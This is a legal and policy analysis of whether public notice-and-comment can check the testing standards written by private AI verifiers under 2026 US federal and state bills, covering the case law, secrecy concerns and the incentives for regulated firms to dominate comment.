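# Whether Public Notice-and-Comment Can Check Privately Drafted Technical AI Standards

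## Public comment, private standards and AI verifiers

In notice-and-comment rulemaking, a public body publishes a draft rule, invites written comments from anyone, considers them and issues a final text with its reasons. Federal agencies in the United States have used this procedure since Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act in 1946.

Several American laws and bills of 2026 would give private organisations part of the oversight of artificial intelligence (AI). Such a body is usually called an "independent verification organization" (IVO), or "verifier" for short. It judges an AI system, or the company behind it, against a verifier standard, which is a set of tests, metrics, thresholds and methods that the verifier largely writes itself. Nobody elects the people who write this standard. One proposed safeguard is to publish drafts for public comment, as agencies do with their rules.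 It is an open question whether this would give outsiders real influence or only the appearance of it.

### How notice-and-comment works

The procedure grew out of the New Deal of the 1930s, when Congress delegated broad regulatory powers to agencies. Citizens needed to know about new rules in advance, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *Federal Register Tutorial*, and courts had begun to treat "secret law" as a violation of due process. A 1935 statute therefore created the Federal Register, a single daily publication for government rules. The 1946 Act added the right to comment.

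Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act sets out three steps for making a rule (summarised in Pierce 2015, *The Administrative Conference and Empirical Research*). The agency issues a notice of proposed rulemaking, solicits and considers comments from all interested members of the public, and then issues a final rule with a short statement of the rule's basis and purpose.

The notice contains the proposed text or a description of it, the agency's explanation, a deadline and an address for comments. The comment period is "frequently 60 days", according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *Basic Guide to Rulemaking and SBs* (2024), a federal guide for small businesses. The draft, the comments and the supporting documents go into a public file called the docket. The agency may then adopt, change or withdraw the rule, but it has to justify its choice, and the published final rule includes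 a response to the comments. Most rules take effect no sooner than 30 days after publication. An agency can skip the comment stage for "good cause", such as an emergency. The duty to respond gives the procedure its force because, as Pierce explains, a court may reject a rule if the agency has not adequately answered well-supported criticism.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), for example, a pending bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to write rules for licensing verifiers. If the draft rules barred a verifier from earning more than half its income from any one AI developer, a developer might object that too few companies need verification for any verifier to meet the limit. A consumer group might respond that half is far too high. A retired auditor might notice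 that the draft counts fees but ignores free computing time, which a developer could supply instead of money. The Under Secretary would have to consider all these comments and explain in the final rule why they kept the limit, changed it or extended it to cover computing time. A 60-day comment period would take up a third of the 180 days, leaving the rest for drafting, any White House review and responding to comments.

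### Private standards with public consequences

A technical standard is a document that specifies how to make, do or measure something. It may give the dimensions of a plug or the load a ladder must bear. A testing standard typically names a property, a method of measuring it and a pass mark. Private bodies write many technical standards, including the International Organization for Standardization and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. They do so because most experts work in industry and the professions, and because companies need common specifications whether or not a government asks for them.

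A privately drafted standard begins as advice. It acquires public consequences when a government gives compliance legal effect, as when a city adopts a private electrical code as law or an agency accepts a private certificate of compliance as proof that a product is safe. The private drafters' decisions then bind, or at least affect, people who had no part in the writing.

Connecticut has set up a pilot programme, running to March 2031, in which the state's consumer protection commissioner may approve up to five AI verifiers, according to a bill analysis for the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). If someone sues a company over an injury caused by its AI model, the company may be able to show the court that a verifier had approved the model. The evidence is admissible only for the harms that the state approved the verifier to assess. A company cannot use it after behaving recklessly or misleading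 the verifier, and no company can use it against the attorney general or a state agency. Even with these limits, a company could respond to an injured person's claim with a certificate that rests on a private organisation's pass mark.

The consequences would be heavier under the FRONTIER Act. Developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to retain a licensed verifier. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending in a House committee in September 2026. The Virginia General Assembly has ordered a study of private verification, and California's SB 813 is another bill based on it.

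### The verifier model

The model's main promoter is Fathom, a nonprofit funded by philanthropists. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the model's ideas to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who proposed "regulatory markets" of licensed private regulators, and to the policy writer Dean Ball, who argued for "private governance". Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation.

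Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes an arrangement in which government sets safety outcomes, licensed expert organisations compete to check whether AI systems achieve them, and developers opt in to earn a trusted signal and some legal clarity. The builder, the tester and the standard-setter are separate entities. Fathom would make participation compulsory for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a system. One argument for the model is that legislators understand advanced AI less well than the companies that build it. Another is that a test written into law today may be useless in a year. Fathom praised the FRONTIER Act for letting verifiers improve their methods while the government keeps the power to revoke their licences.

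Critics have focused on verifiers' financial incentives. Developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers, and the Institute for Law & AI argues that this gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. A verifier that depends on developers for its income also has no commercial reason to satisfy anyone else who submits public comments.

A second difficulty is that governments and verifiers do not divide the work of setting standards cleanly. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* has governments setting goals and verifiers who "develop technical criteria" to measure whether a company has met them. Fathom wrote that verifiers in the Connecticut pilot would assess products against safety standards "set by the state". Yet according to the Connecticut General Assembly's analysis, each applicant names the harms it means to prevent and then proposes, for each risk, a definition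 of the acceptable level, the metrics, the target levels and the testing protocol. The state approves these proposals but does not write them.

The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, goes further in fixing the outcome, but only in very general terms. A developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. A catastrophe means, roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The definition of acceptable precautions gives no method for estimating the probabilities and no common unit for comparing a medical discovery with a cyberattack. Much of the work of supplying these would fall to the verifier.

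### Where comment could enter

Public comment could bear on the government's outcomes, on the criteria for licensing verifiers, or on a verifier's own tests.

Notice-and-comment is regularly used to debate the outcomes that rules should require. Every regulation under the FRONTIER Act would have to follow section 553, including minimum requirements for the safety frameworks that developers must write. But the bill itself contains the broad definition of acceptable risk, and an agency cannot rewrite a statute in response to comments. Outsiders can try to influence that definition only while Congress is drafting the bill. Some outsiders did give input on the bill. The sponsors released a discussion draft in June, and Representative Scott Peters later credited "input from researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" with producing a better bill, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce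 Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Peters was praising a bill he sponsors, and Congress had no obligation to respond to the people who gave input.

Licensing criteria would also go through ordinary notice-and-comment. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the licensing rule among three rulemakings with 180-day deadlines. The rule would cover conflicts of interest, the contents of an application and minimum requirements for assessments. Commenters could use this stage to seek more openness later, for example by proposing that every applicant publish its metrics. The Under Secretary could probably adopt such a requirement, since the bill allows any other rules reasonably necessary to run the licensing system.

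The verifier's own tests are the hardest part to check through public comment. Under the FRONTIER Act, an applicant for a licence submits a plan with its proposed "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies". The Under Secretary must find every element of the plan adequate, and expert panels may advise. The licensing provisions do not provide for public comment on the plan, even though it may contain the choices that matter most. Connecticut's application process has no public comment step either, according to the bill analysis. This follows the usual legal pattern, in which general rules get a comment period but decisions about one applicant often do not.

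A verifier checking whether an AI system will help a user plan a cyberattack might ask the system 20 questions once each, or keep up a conversation with it for hundreds of turns. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, an account of a February 2026 workshop, reports that typical evaluations use a handful of prompts, while real failures emerge over long interactions. The same system could therefore pass the short test and fail the long one. Whether the pass mark should allow one harmful answer in a thousand attempts depends on how much danger people are prepared to live with, and engineers have no special standing to decide that.

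Secrecy is the most serious practical obstacle to opening such choices to comment. A developer that knows the exact test questions can train its system to pass them, and some questions about weapons are dangerous to publish. The Federation of American Scientists describes a voluntary federal framework under which even developers cannot examine the benchmarks, because they are classified. Verifiers competing for business will also want to keep their methods from one another. But a verifier could publish what it measures, for how long and with what pass mark, while withholding the questions.

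Public comment would also slow verifiers down. The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary revoke a verifier's licence when new technology makes its methods obsolete, so verifiers would have to keep revising them, with a 60-day comment period delaying each revision. If several verifiers use different tests, outsiders would also have to read several drafts. The public would eventually learn something about the methods, because the bill requires developers to publish assessment reports describing them. But the published versions may omit trade secrets, security details and the developer's risk-prevention mechanisms, and they would appear after the test, too late to change it.

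### What would count as real input

Supporters of public comment value it for legitimacy and for information. People have more reason to accept a rule if they had a chance to object to it and can read why the objection failed. The Office of the Federal Register calls rulemaking "participatory democracy", in contrast to the representative kind in Congress. Drafters also learn from comments, as they did about the free computing time in the licensing example. Pierce writes that most scholars long thought the process worked well and was even-handed because, in theory, the people who gain from strict regulation can influence the outcome as much as the firms that bear its costs.

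Sceptics regard comment as largely a formality because, they argue, the important decisions are made before the draft appears. Pierce, who bases this view on studies of federal rulemaking, describes agencies that try to publish a proposal virtually identical to the final rule. They do this partly because courts require the draft to foreshadow the final text, so an agency that makes a large change after reading the comments risks having a court strike down the rule. Pierce adds that regulated firms dominate both the early meetings and the detailed comments. On this view, an ineffective comment period may be worse than none because it makes it look as if the public agreed to a private bargain.

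Both positions need adjustment before they apply to verifiers. Inviting comments voluntarily would not in itself bring a private verifier under the rule about foreshadowing, so it could change its draft more freely than an agency can. It could also ignore every comment. And it might well have built its software and lined up its first customers before it published anything, in which case the sceptics' point about timing would fully apply. Supporters can fairly reply that even comments that change nothing leave a record, which a licensing official or a journalist may use later.

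The disagreement is partly one of fact, and four tests of real input make it possible to judge the evidence:

- Access: outsiders can see the draft and understand it.
- Participation: they comment on it.
- Response: the drafter must answer them.
- Effect: the text changes for reasons they gave.

Passing one test does not guarantee passing the next. An agency can publish a draft that nobody outside the industry reads, or answer a thousand comments and change nothing. Effect is the hardest to establish, because a text may change after a comment for other reasons. The drafter may have had second thoughts, or a company may have made the same point in a private meeting. An unchanged text is also ambiguous, because the drafter may have rejected a comment that was wrong. In the licensing example, the auditor's comment would pass the effect test if the final rule counted free computing time and the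 Under Secretary gave the auditor's reason for counting it. A challenge to a verifier's pass mark under the FRONTIER Act might fail the first test, because the licensing provisions do not require anyone to publish the plan that contains the pass mark.

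## What the law requires when a private verifier writes the standard

Federal agencies have to take public comments seriously because a court can throw out a rule if the agency did not properly answer its critics, but private verifiers face no such review. The laws and bills of 2026 apply notice-and-comment mainly to the rules that governments write about verifiers, not to the verifiers' own tests.

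### What gives a comment force

Section 553 requires an agency to consider comments and state its rule's basis and purpose, but it does not mention replies to commenters. Courts derived the duty to respond from these requirements and from section 706, which requires courts to set aside agency action that is arbitrary or capricious. The Supreme Court restated in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that an agency must consider and respond to significant comments.

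*United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products* (1977) concerned a technical threshold. To prevent botulism, the Food and Drug Administration required processors to heat smoked fish to a set temperature for half an hour. Commenters replied that this would ruin smoked whitefish as a commercial product. The agency did not answer them, and it had not disclosed the scientific data behind its numbers. An appeals court refused to enforce the rule against a whitefish processor.

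An agency has to respond only to "significant" comments. In *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., described these as comments that would be relevant if true and would require a change in the rule if the agency accepted them. A letter showing that a proposed test misses failures in long conversations would probably qualify, but letters expressing alarm about AI might not, even if the agency received a thousand of them.

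Judges ask whether the agency looked at the evidence and gave reasons connecting it to the choice, not whether they would have written the same rule. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The federal road-safety agency had required new cars to protect their occupants automatically, with either airbags or self-fastening seat belts. It dropped the requirement in 1981, partly because carmakers planned to install belts that owners could easily detach. The Supreme Court found the decision arbitrary because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone and so, in the Court's phrase, had "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem".

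In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court applied the same test to an unanswered comment. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had written one plan to reduce ozone-forming pollution from industry in 23 states, with limits based on which controls were cost-effective across the group. Commenters had warned that the calculation might change if some states dropped out. Separate court orders then removed twelve, at least temporarily. The Court voted five to four to suspend the plan for the challengers while the litigation continued, finding that the EPA had probably failed to give a reasoned reply. Justice Amy Coney Barrett argued in dissent that the commenters had barely raised the point and that the EPA's method did not seem to depend on the number of states. If the majority was right, an agency that ignores even a loosely worded objection risks having its rule suspended.

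Courts also require a final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, meaning that readers could have seen any change coming. In *Long Island Care at Home v. Coke* (2007), the Labor Department had proposed wage protections for some home-care workers and then adopted the opposite rule. The Supreme Court allowed this because anyone reading a proposal should realise that the agency may reject it. But an agency that proposed a pass mark for cyberattack tests could not then adopt a rule about vetting a developer's staff. It would have to publish a new draft so that people who did not object to the first one could comment on the second.

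Courts can enforce these requirements only if somebody is able to sue. A challenger in federal court must show a concrete injury, and having sent in a comment is not enough. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), environmental groups challenged the Forest Service's decision to exempt small timber projects from public notice and comment. The Supreme Court held that losing the chance to comment is not an injury unless the person also has a concrete interest at stake. A developer that must pay for an assessment can usually meet this requirement, but someone who fears that a dangerous model will pass a weak test may find it much harder.

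A challenger who wins in court may still face the same rule, because the court normally sends it back and the agency may adopt it again with better reasons. The duty to respond to comments therefore guarantees only an explanation, though the risk of losing in court also gives agencies a reason to fix a rule they cannot defend.

### What changes when a private body holds the pen

The Administrative Procedure Act applies to authorities of the US government, so sections 553 and 706 do not apply when a private body adopts its own standard and no government acts on it. Many such bodies invite comments, but the Act does not require them to read what they receive. Other laws, including antitrust law, still apply. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association was deciding whether its model electrical code should permit plastic tubing around wires. Makers of steel tubing recruited 230 people to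 join the association and vote against the change, which failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the steel makers had no immunity from the antitrust laws. The plaintiff was a maker of plastic tubing that had lost sales, and a householder who thought the code unsafe would not have had an antitrust claim.

More of the notice-and-comment procedure applies when an agency must approve a privately written text. A stock exchange such as the Long-Term Stock Exchange files its proposed rules with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes them for comment, and the Federal Trade Commission does much the same with industry guidelines on children's online privacy. Anyone can comment, and a court can review the approval. But the SEC must approve an exchange's rule if it is consistent with the securities statutes, even if a commenter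 has proposed a better one. The agency must also give the reasons for its decision, though it did not write the text and may know less about it than the people who did.

The agency cannot adopt the drafter's analysis without checking it. In *Susquehanna International Group v. SEC* (2017), trading firms objected to a plan by the private clearing house for stock options to raise money from the exchanges that owned it. The SEC had approved the plan, relying heavily on the clearing house's own analysis. The appeals court sent the case back because the SEC's "unquestioning reliance" on that analysis was not enough, and the SEC had to examine it critically or do its own. A court would presumably require the same of an official approving a verifier's methods, if someone with a concrete injury sued.

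An agency can also incorporate a private standard by reference. For example, it can issue a rule requiring ladders to comply with a named edition of a private ladder standard, without printing the standard's text. The private text then has the force of law. Congress encouraged the practice in the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act, signed in March 1996, which directed agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies where practical.

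Here the agency does go through notice-and-comment, and it must answer significant objections to adopting the standard, but only after the drafting is over. The agency can adopt the standard, reject it or adopt it with exceptions. It cannot reopen the private committee's deliberations, and making many exceptions defeats the purpose of borrowing the text. A commenter who objects to one number in a 90-page standard is asking the agency to depart from what experts agreed on.

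Access is also a problem because private standards bodies hold copyright in their texts and often charge for them. Federal law requires incorporated material to be "reasonably available" to the people it affects, but not necessarily free. In 2023, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that a nonprofit, Public.Resource.Org, could post incorporated standards online without charge. The ruling helps people read a standard once it has become law, but doesn't give them access to the private committee's drafts.

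Incorporation also fixes the text, because the Federal Register's regulations limit it to the edition that the Register's director has approved. A new edition needs a new rulemaking. This protects the public from changes that no official has examined, but it suits AI testing badly because verifiers are supposed to keep revising their methods. A legislature can avoid the delay of rulemaking by referring loosely to "best practices" and letting the meaning change over time, but then no agency puts the changes out for comment.

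### The constitutional minimum

The Constitution also limits how much federal power a private body may exercise. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". Congress then passed a law under which private boards proposed coal prices and a public commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the commission's authority.

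*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) shows how light the supervision can be. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects money from telephone companies to subsidise service in rural areas, schools and elsewhere. A private company estimates how much the programme will need, and its projections take effect if the FCC does nothing for 14 days. Challengers called this a rubber stamp. The Supreme Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three, holding that the company only advises the FCC, which makes the decisions.

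The FRONTIER Act would probably satisfy this rule, because the Under Secretary would approve each verifier's plan and only the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model. The bill is weaker on changes made after licensing. An applicant must explain how its benchmarks and methods will keep pace with technology, but the bill does not expressly require a new finding each time they change. A verifier could therefore use tests that no official had approved, although the Under Secretary could revoke its licence if the tests became obsolete.

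The constitutional rule is of limited use to outsiders. It requires a government official to be in charge of the private body, but it doesn't require the official to consult anyone else.

### The federal texts

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. Section 112 would have required the director of a Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write regulations for licensing verifiers. Each applicant would have proposed one set of benchmarks and methods for judging whether a developer's precautions were adequate, and another for checking whether the developer had complied with the law. The director would have had to find the applicant's plan adequate for each category of catastrophic risk.

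The draft expressly applied section 553, which requires public notice and comment, to the centre's fees and to regulations on developers' transparency duties, but did not mention it when directing that licensing regulations be written. Section 553 would probably have covered those regulations too, although a lawyer could argue that Congress had left it out on purpose, because the Administrative Procedure Act provides that a later statute can override it only expressly. The July bill removes the doubt by applying section 553 to every regulation.

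The June draft offered commenters more in another respect. It would have let the Secretary of Commerce regulate the "thresholds, methodologies, and other considerations" that developers use to assess and manage catastrophic risk. The public could then have commented on the methods themselves, in a rulemaking where the Secretary had a duty to respond. The Secretary would also have had to consult academics, the open-source community, and private and public bodies, though the draft did not name consumer groups. The power to regulate would have expired after three years.

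The July bill does not list that power. Its sponsors describe what remains as "narrow notice-and-comment rulemaking authority" in the section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The bill still requires regulations setting minimum requirements for assessments. Someone who thinks verifiers should test models in conversations of several hundred turns would do best to comment on those regulations, since the Under Secretary could make such tests a minimum for every verifier.

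Once those regulations are in place, each licence is a separate decision. Such decisions are adjudication rather than rulemaking, so section 553 does not cover them. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. LTV* (1990), the Supreme Court declined to add procedures to informal adjudication beyond the few that statutes require. A rejected applicant could sue, and perhaps a competitor could too. The Under Secretary would need reasons for approving a plan but would not have to invite or answer public objections.

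Outsiders have a limited chance to comment through the expert panels that may advise on licences. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 generally requires such panels to have balanced membership, meet in public and accept written statements, with exceptions for classified material and trade secrets. The bill's licensing provisions do not exempt the panels, so the 1972 Act would probably apply. A panel could still leave the statements it receives unanswered.

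Secrecy would limit what such a statement could include. The June draft barred the centre from publishing, without consent, information it received in its work from companies and nonprofits able to develop or evaluate advanced AI. That work included licensing verifiers, so the bar could have covered the verifiers' plans. The July bill is somewhat more open. It exempts assessment reports, summaries and supporting materials from the Freedom of Information Act but does not list applicants' plans. A journalist could request a plan, although the applicant could still object that it contained trade secrets.

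The U.S. House of Representatives bill also lets the U.S. Attorney General, and any state attorney general who has chosen to receive the reports, ask the Under Secretary to check whether a developer's redaction is justified. It gives members of the public no equivalent right.

The verifier would also be hard to sue. A licensed verifier would be immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the injured person would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence". A verifier that had acted consistently with its legal obligations could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. The June draft also gave verifiers immunity, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Few organisations would assess a frontier model if one mistake could bankrupt them, but immunity removes one of the main reasons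 a private drafter has to take a warning seriously. If an engineer told a verifier that its test was too short and was later proved right, victims could hardly ever use that warning as evidence against the verifier.

The bill would block states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party auditing or incident reporting, the legal news service MLex (2026) reported. The sponsors' summary lists Illinois SB 315 as a target. California's SB 813 might survive, because it does not require developers to do anything.

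### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the bill's legal form had changed several times. In an early version, the Attorney General, with input from stakeholders, would have written regulations on what a private certifier's plan had to contain. A later version gave a new state commission the power to adopt regulations. By June the commission was to develop "standards", and under the final law an existing body, the Government Operations Agency, is to develop "criteria".

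The legal benefit to developers also shrank. Under the early version, courts would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless an injured person rebutted that presumption. Under the final law, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is relevant to such a case but not conclusive.

The June version would have put the state in charge of much more of the technical work. A seven-member commission would have written "minimum compliance" standards, for checking whether a system met state law, and "advanced safety" standards, for systems that went well beyond it. Independent experts could have submitted advanced standards for the commission to evaluate. The Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the state assembly, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), lists Fathom as the bill's sponsor and several technology trade associations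 among its opponents.

One objection, from the California Chamber of Commerce, was that the bill did not make clear whether the commission's standards had to go through the state's Administrative Procedure Act, or whether they would be advice or binding benchmarks. The Chamber warned of "quasi-regulatory standards" that escaped notice-and-comment, evidentiary standards and judicial review. It had an interest in the outcome, since it represents businesses that the standards would have affected, but its legal point was fair. The committee's staff suggested that the bill's author might tie the adoption of standards to the state act.

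The legislature removed the commission and its two tiers of standards rather than take up that suggestion. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write application requirements, criteria for designating verifiers, and procedures for suspending them. An applicant must submit the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use. The law contains no express comment period for these proposals or for the agency's criteria.

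The law requires the agency to set up working groups to gather input on standards and criteria. Their members must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Including competitors may stop one company from shaping the criteria around its own product, but it will do little to counter an interest that all the companies share, such as cheap assessments. The agency must also consult "as appropriate" with any of the listed groups, which include consumer, labour and civil society organisations, but none of these has a guaranteed seat. The agency must report the working groups' findings to the legislature, but it need not explain why it rejected anyone's advice.

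#### Whether the state act still applies

California's Administrative Procedure Act probably fills part of this gap. It defines a regulation as any rule or "standard of general application" that a state agency adopts to implement or interpret the law it administers. An agency may not use such a rule without going through the Act's rulemaking procedure, even if it calls the rule a guideline or a criterion. Lawyers call rules that skip the procedure "underground regulations". In *Tidewater Marine Western v. Bradshaw* (1996), the California Supreme Court held that a labour agency's enforcement policy was void for this reason, because it applied generally and interpreted or implemented the law.

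Criteria for designating verifiers would very likely meet both conditions. They would apply to every applicant, and they would add detail to a statute that uses only general terms such as "sufficient technical expertise". SB 813 also contains no exemption from the procedure, and under the state act a later law can override the procedure only if it does so expressly.

The agency could argue that it is not making rules. Designation is voluntary, and the law often uses the word "identifying" for requirements and criteria, which sounds more like compiling existing practice. The legislature also authorised the same agency to adopt regulations in a companion law, AB 1405, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), but did not do so in SB 813. However, under the state act a power to make regulations may be implied, and the agency would use its criteria to reject real applicants. These facts seem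 to matter more than the choice of word. No court has yet decided the question.

If the state act applies, commenters would in some ways be better off than under federal law. The California Law Revision Commission's *Administrative Rulemaking* (1999) describes features that the code still has. The agency must answer "each objection" to its proposal, though it may answer repetitive comments as a group. Anyone interested may demand a public hearing. If the agency wants to rely on new documents, it must allow more time for comment. A separate body, the Office of Administrative Law, must approve the regulation before it takes effect, checking among other things that it is clear, necessary and within the agency's authority.

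Going to court is also easier in California, where any interested person may ask a court to rule on whether a regulation is valid. Anyone can also take the cheaper route of asking the Office of Administrative Law to determine whether an agency is using an underground regulation.

The state act would cover a verifier's own benchmark only if the agency made it a general requirement. Otherwise the benchmark is a private applicant's method, not a state agency's rule, and does not apply to other verifiers. The agency would have to reply to a retired auditor who used the state procedure to object that its conflict-of-interest criteria ignored free computing time, but nobody would have to reply if the same auditor objected that one verifier's test had only 20 questions.

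In 1999 California agencies had to give public notice of their audit criteria before using them, and the California Law Revision Commission proposed an exception for criteria whose disclosure would help lawbreakers avoid detection. The exception the legislature adopted covers criteria for an agency's own staff, so it does not clearly allow the Government Operations Agency to keep its rules for outside verifiers secret. But it suggests a sensible limit on secrecy, because it protects a document only where publication would defeat the audit's purpose.

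SB 813 sets a looser rule for verifiers. Once a year, starting no sooner than 12 months after designation, a verifier must send the agency and the legislature a report that includes "summaries" of its standards and methods. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. In any published version, it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The law does not itself require anyone to publish the report. Even if the agency published it, the public would read only a summary of methods that had already been in use for a year.

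An injured person has one indirect way to challenge a verifier's standard. Because the audit is only relevant evidence, the person can argue in court that the test was too short or the pass mark too lenient. A judge or jury would then examine the method much as a commenter might have wanted an official to, but only after the injury.

#### The auditor registry

AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day, regulates AI auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell a covered AI audit in California without registering with the Government Operations Agency. Registered auditors must meet standards of independence and integrity. According to CalMatters, the agency has express power to adopt regulations, so any rules it makes about registration should go through the state act, which requires it to respond to public comments.

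The public can also report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which may investigate and remove the auditor from the registry. This could catch an auditor who hid a financial interest in a client, but it is unlikely to help someone who thinks an honest auditor is using a poor test.

At the same time, California was considering a more public way to write auditing rules. Two bills on companion chatbots, AB 2023 and SB 1119, would have the Attorney General set professional standards for auditors by regulation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The public could then comment on the standards before auditors started work. But revisions would be slower, and the burden would be heavier on an office that may have few AI specialists.

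### Illinois and Connecticut

Unlike California, Illinois made audits compulsory. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July, requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The law requires auditors to work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", as quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. This works like a loose form of incorporation by reference, without a named document or edition. The phrase has a settled meaning in financial auditing because professional bodies have published detailed standards for decades, but AI auditing has no comparable standards. In opposing an audit bill, the California Chamber of Commerce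 and three technology trade groups described the field as "virtually non-existent" and lacking comprehensive standards. They had reason to stress the gap, but Fathom and other supporters of verification also say that reliable standards are missing.

In practice, the first auditors and their clients will strongly influence what counts as "generally accepted". The duties the California committee lists do not include public comment on audit methods. An auditor must describe its methodology in its report, which state officials may see, but the public is entitled only to a high-level summary of the findings. A later auditor could adopt the same method and call it standard practice, even though outsiders might know very little about it.

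An Illinois auditor has a narrower job than a federal verifier would. It checks whether a developer has complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own published safety framework, and does not have to decide whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks. This leaves less room for disputed value judgements, but the auditor must still decide how much evidence is enough and what counts as a "material" deviation.

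Connecticut's pilot, in which applicants propose their own metrics and protocols to the state's consumer protection commissioner, is closer to the licensing model. Like most states, Connecticut requires notice and comment for regulations of general application, so the public could comment on general rules about the programme. But approval of one applicant's protocol is a decision about that applicant and has no public comment step. The commissioner could choose to invite comments, which would not be a large task because the pilot allows at most five verifiers.

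Other states may choose differently. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, expects more of them to follow California in 2027, according to MLex. Ohio already has a bill on independent verification.

### Who drafts, comments, answers and sues

"By right" in the table means under a legal duty to accept comments, as opposed to an invitation that the drafter can withdraw.

| Rule or standard | Who drafts | Who may comment | Who must answer | Who can sue |
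|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federal rule | Agency | Anyone | Agency, on significant comments | Anyone with a concrete injury |
| Private body's own standard | Private body | Nobody by right | Nobody | People with a contract, injury or antitrust claim |
| Stock exchange rule | Exchange | Anyone | SEC, on whether the rule fits the statute | Anyone whom the approval injures |
| Private standard incorporated by reference | Private body | Anyone, on whether the agency should adopt it | Agency | Anyone whom the agency's rule injures |
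| FRONTIER Act: licensing rules | Under Secretary | Anyone | Under Secretary, on significant comments | Anyone with a concrete injury |
| FRONTIER Act: verifier's tests | Verifier, with the Under Secretary's approval | Nobody by right, except perhaps through an expert panel | Nobody | Rejected applicants, and perhaps competitors, over the licence; injured people only for wilful misconduct |
| SB 813: designation criteria | Government Operations Agency | Anyone, if the state act applies | The agency, on each objection, if the state act applies | Any interested person |
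| SB 813: verifier's methods | Verifier | Nobody by right | Nobody | Injured people can dispute the audit in a case against the developer |
| AB 1405: regulations on auditors | Government Operations Agency | Anyone | The agency, on each objection | Any interested person |
| Illinois SB 315: audit methods | Auditors and professional bodies | Nobody by right | Nobody | People with a claim under ordinary private law |
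| Connecticut pilot: metrics and protocols | Applicant, with the commissioner's approval | Nobody by right | Nobody | Injured people can dispute the evidence in a case against the company |

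## Why theory predicts that regulated firms will dominate comment

Anyone could comment on the FRONTIER Act's licensing rules, but an AI developer would have far more reason to do so than a member of the public. Scholars explain the imbalance mainly by who bears the cost of a rule and who has the resources to understand it. Some accept that firms will dominate but still think comment is useful, because it alerts legislators or gives regulators facts they lack.

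### Concentrated costs and scattered benefits

The economist Mancur Olson set out the basic argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Many people may share an interest without any of them having a reason to work for it, because each would bear the full cost of the effort and receive a tiny share of the benefit. A small group whose members each have a lot at stake organizes more easily.

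Suppose a proposed safety standard would cost five firms $20 million each and benefit 100 million people by $1 each. Total cost and total benefit are both $100 million. Suppose also that a thorough comment, prepared by lawyers and engineers, costs $100,000. A firm breaks even if its comment lowers the chance of adoption by half a percentage point, since 0.5% of $20 million is $100,000. If the five firms split the cost through a trade association, they break even at a tenth of a percentage point.

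A citizen who could raise the chance of adoption by half a percentage point could expect to gain half a cent by commenting. Even if the comment were certain to decide the matter, the citizen would gain only $1. The 100 million beneficiaries could buy an equally good comment for a tenth of a cent each, but somebody would have to collect the money, and people who refused to pay would still get their dollar. If the benefit were $3 each, the standard would be worth three times its cost, but still no individual would have a reason to write.

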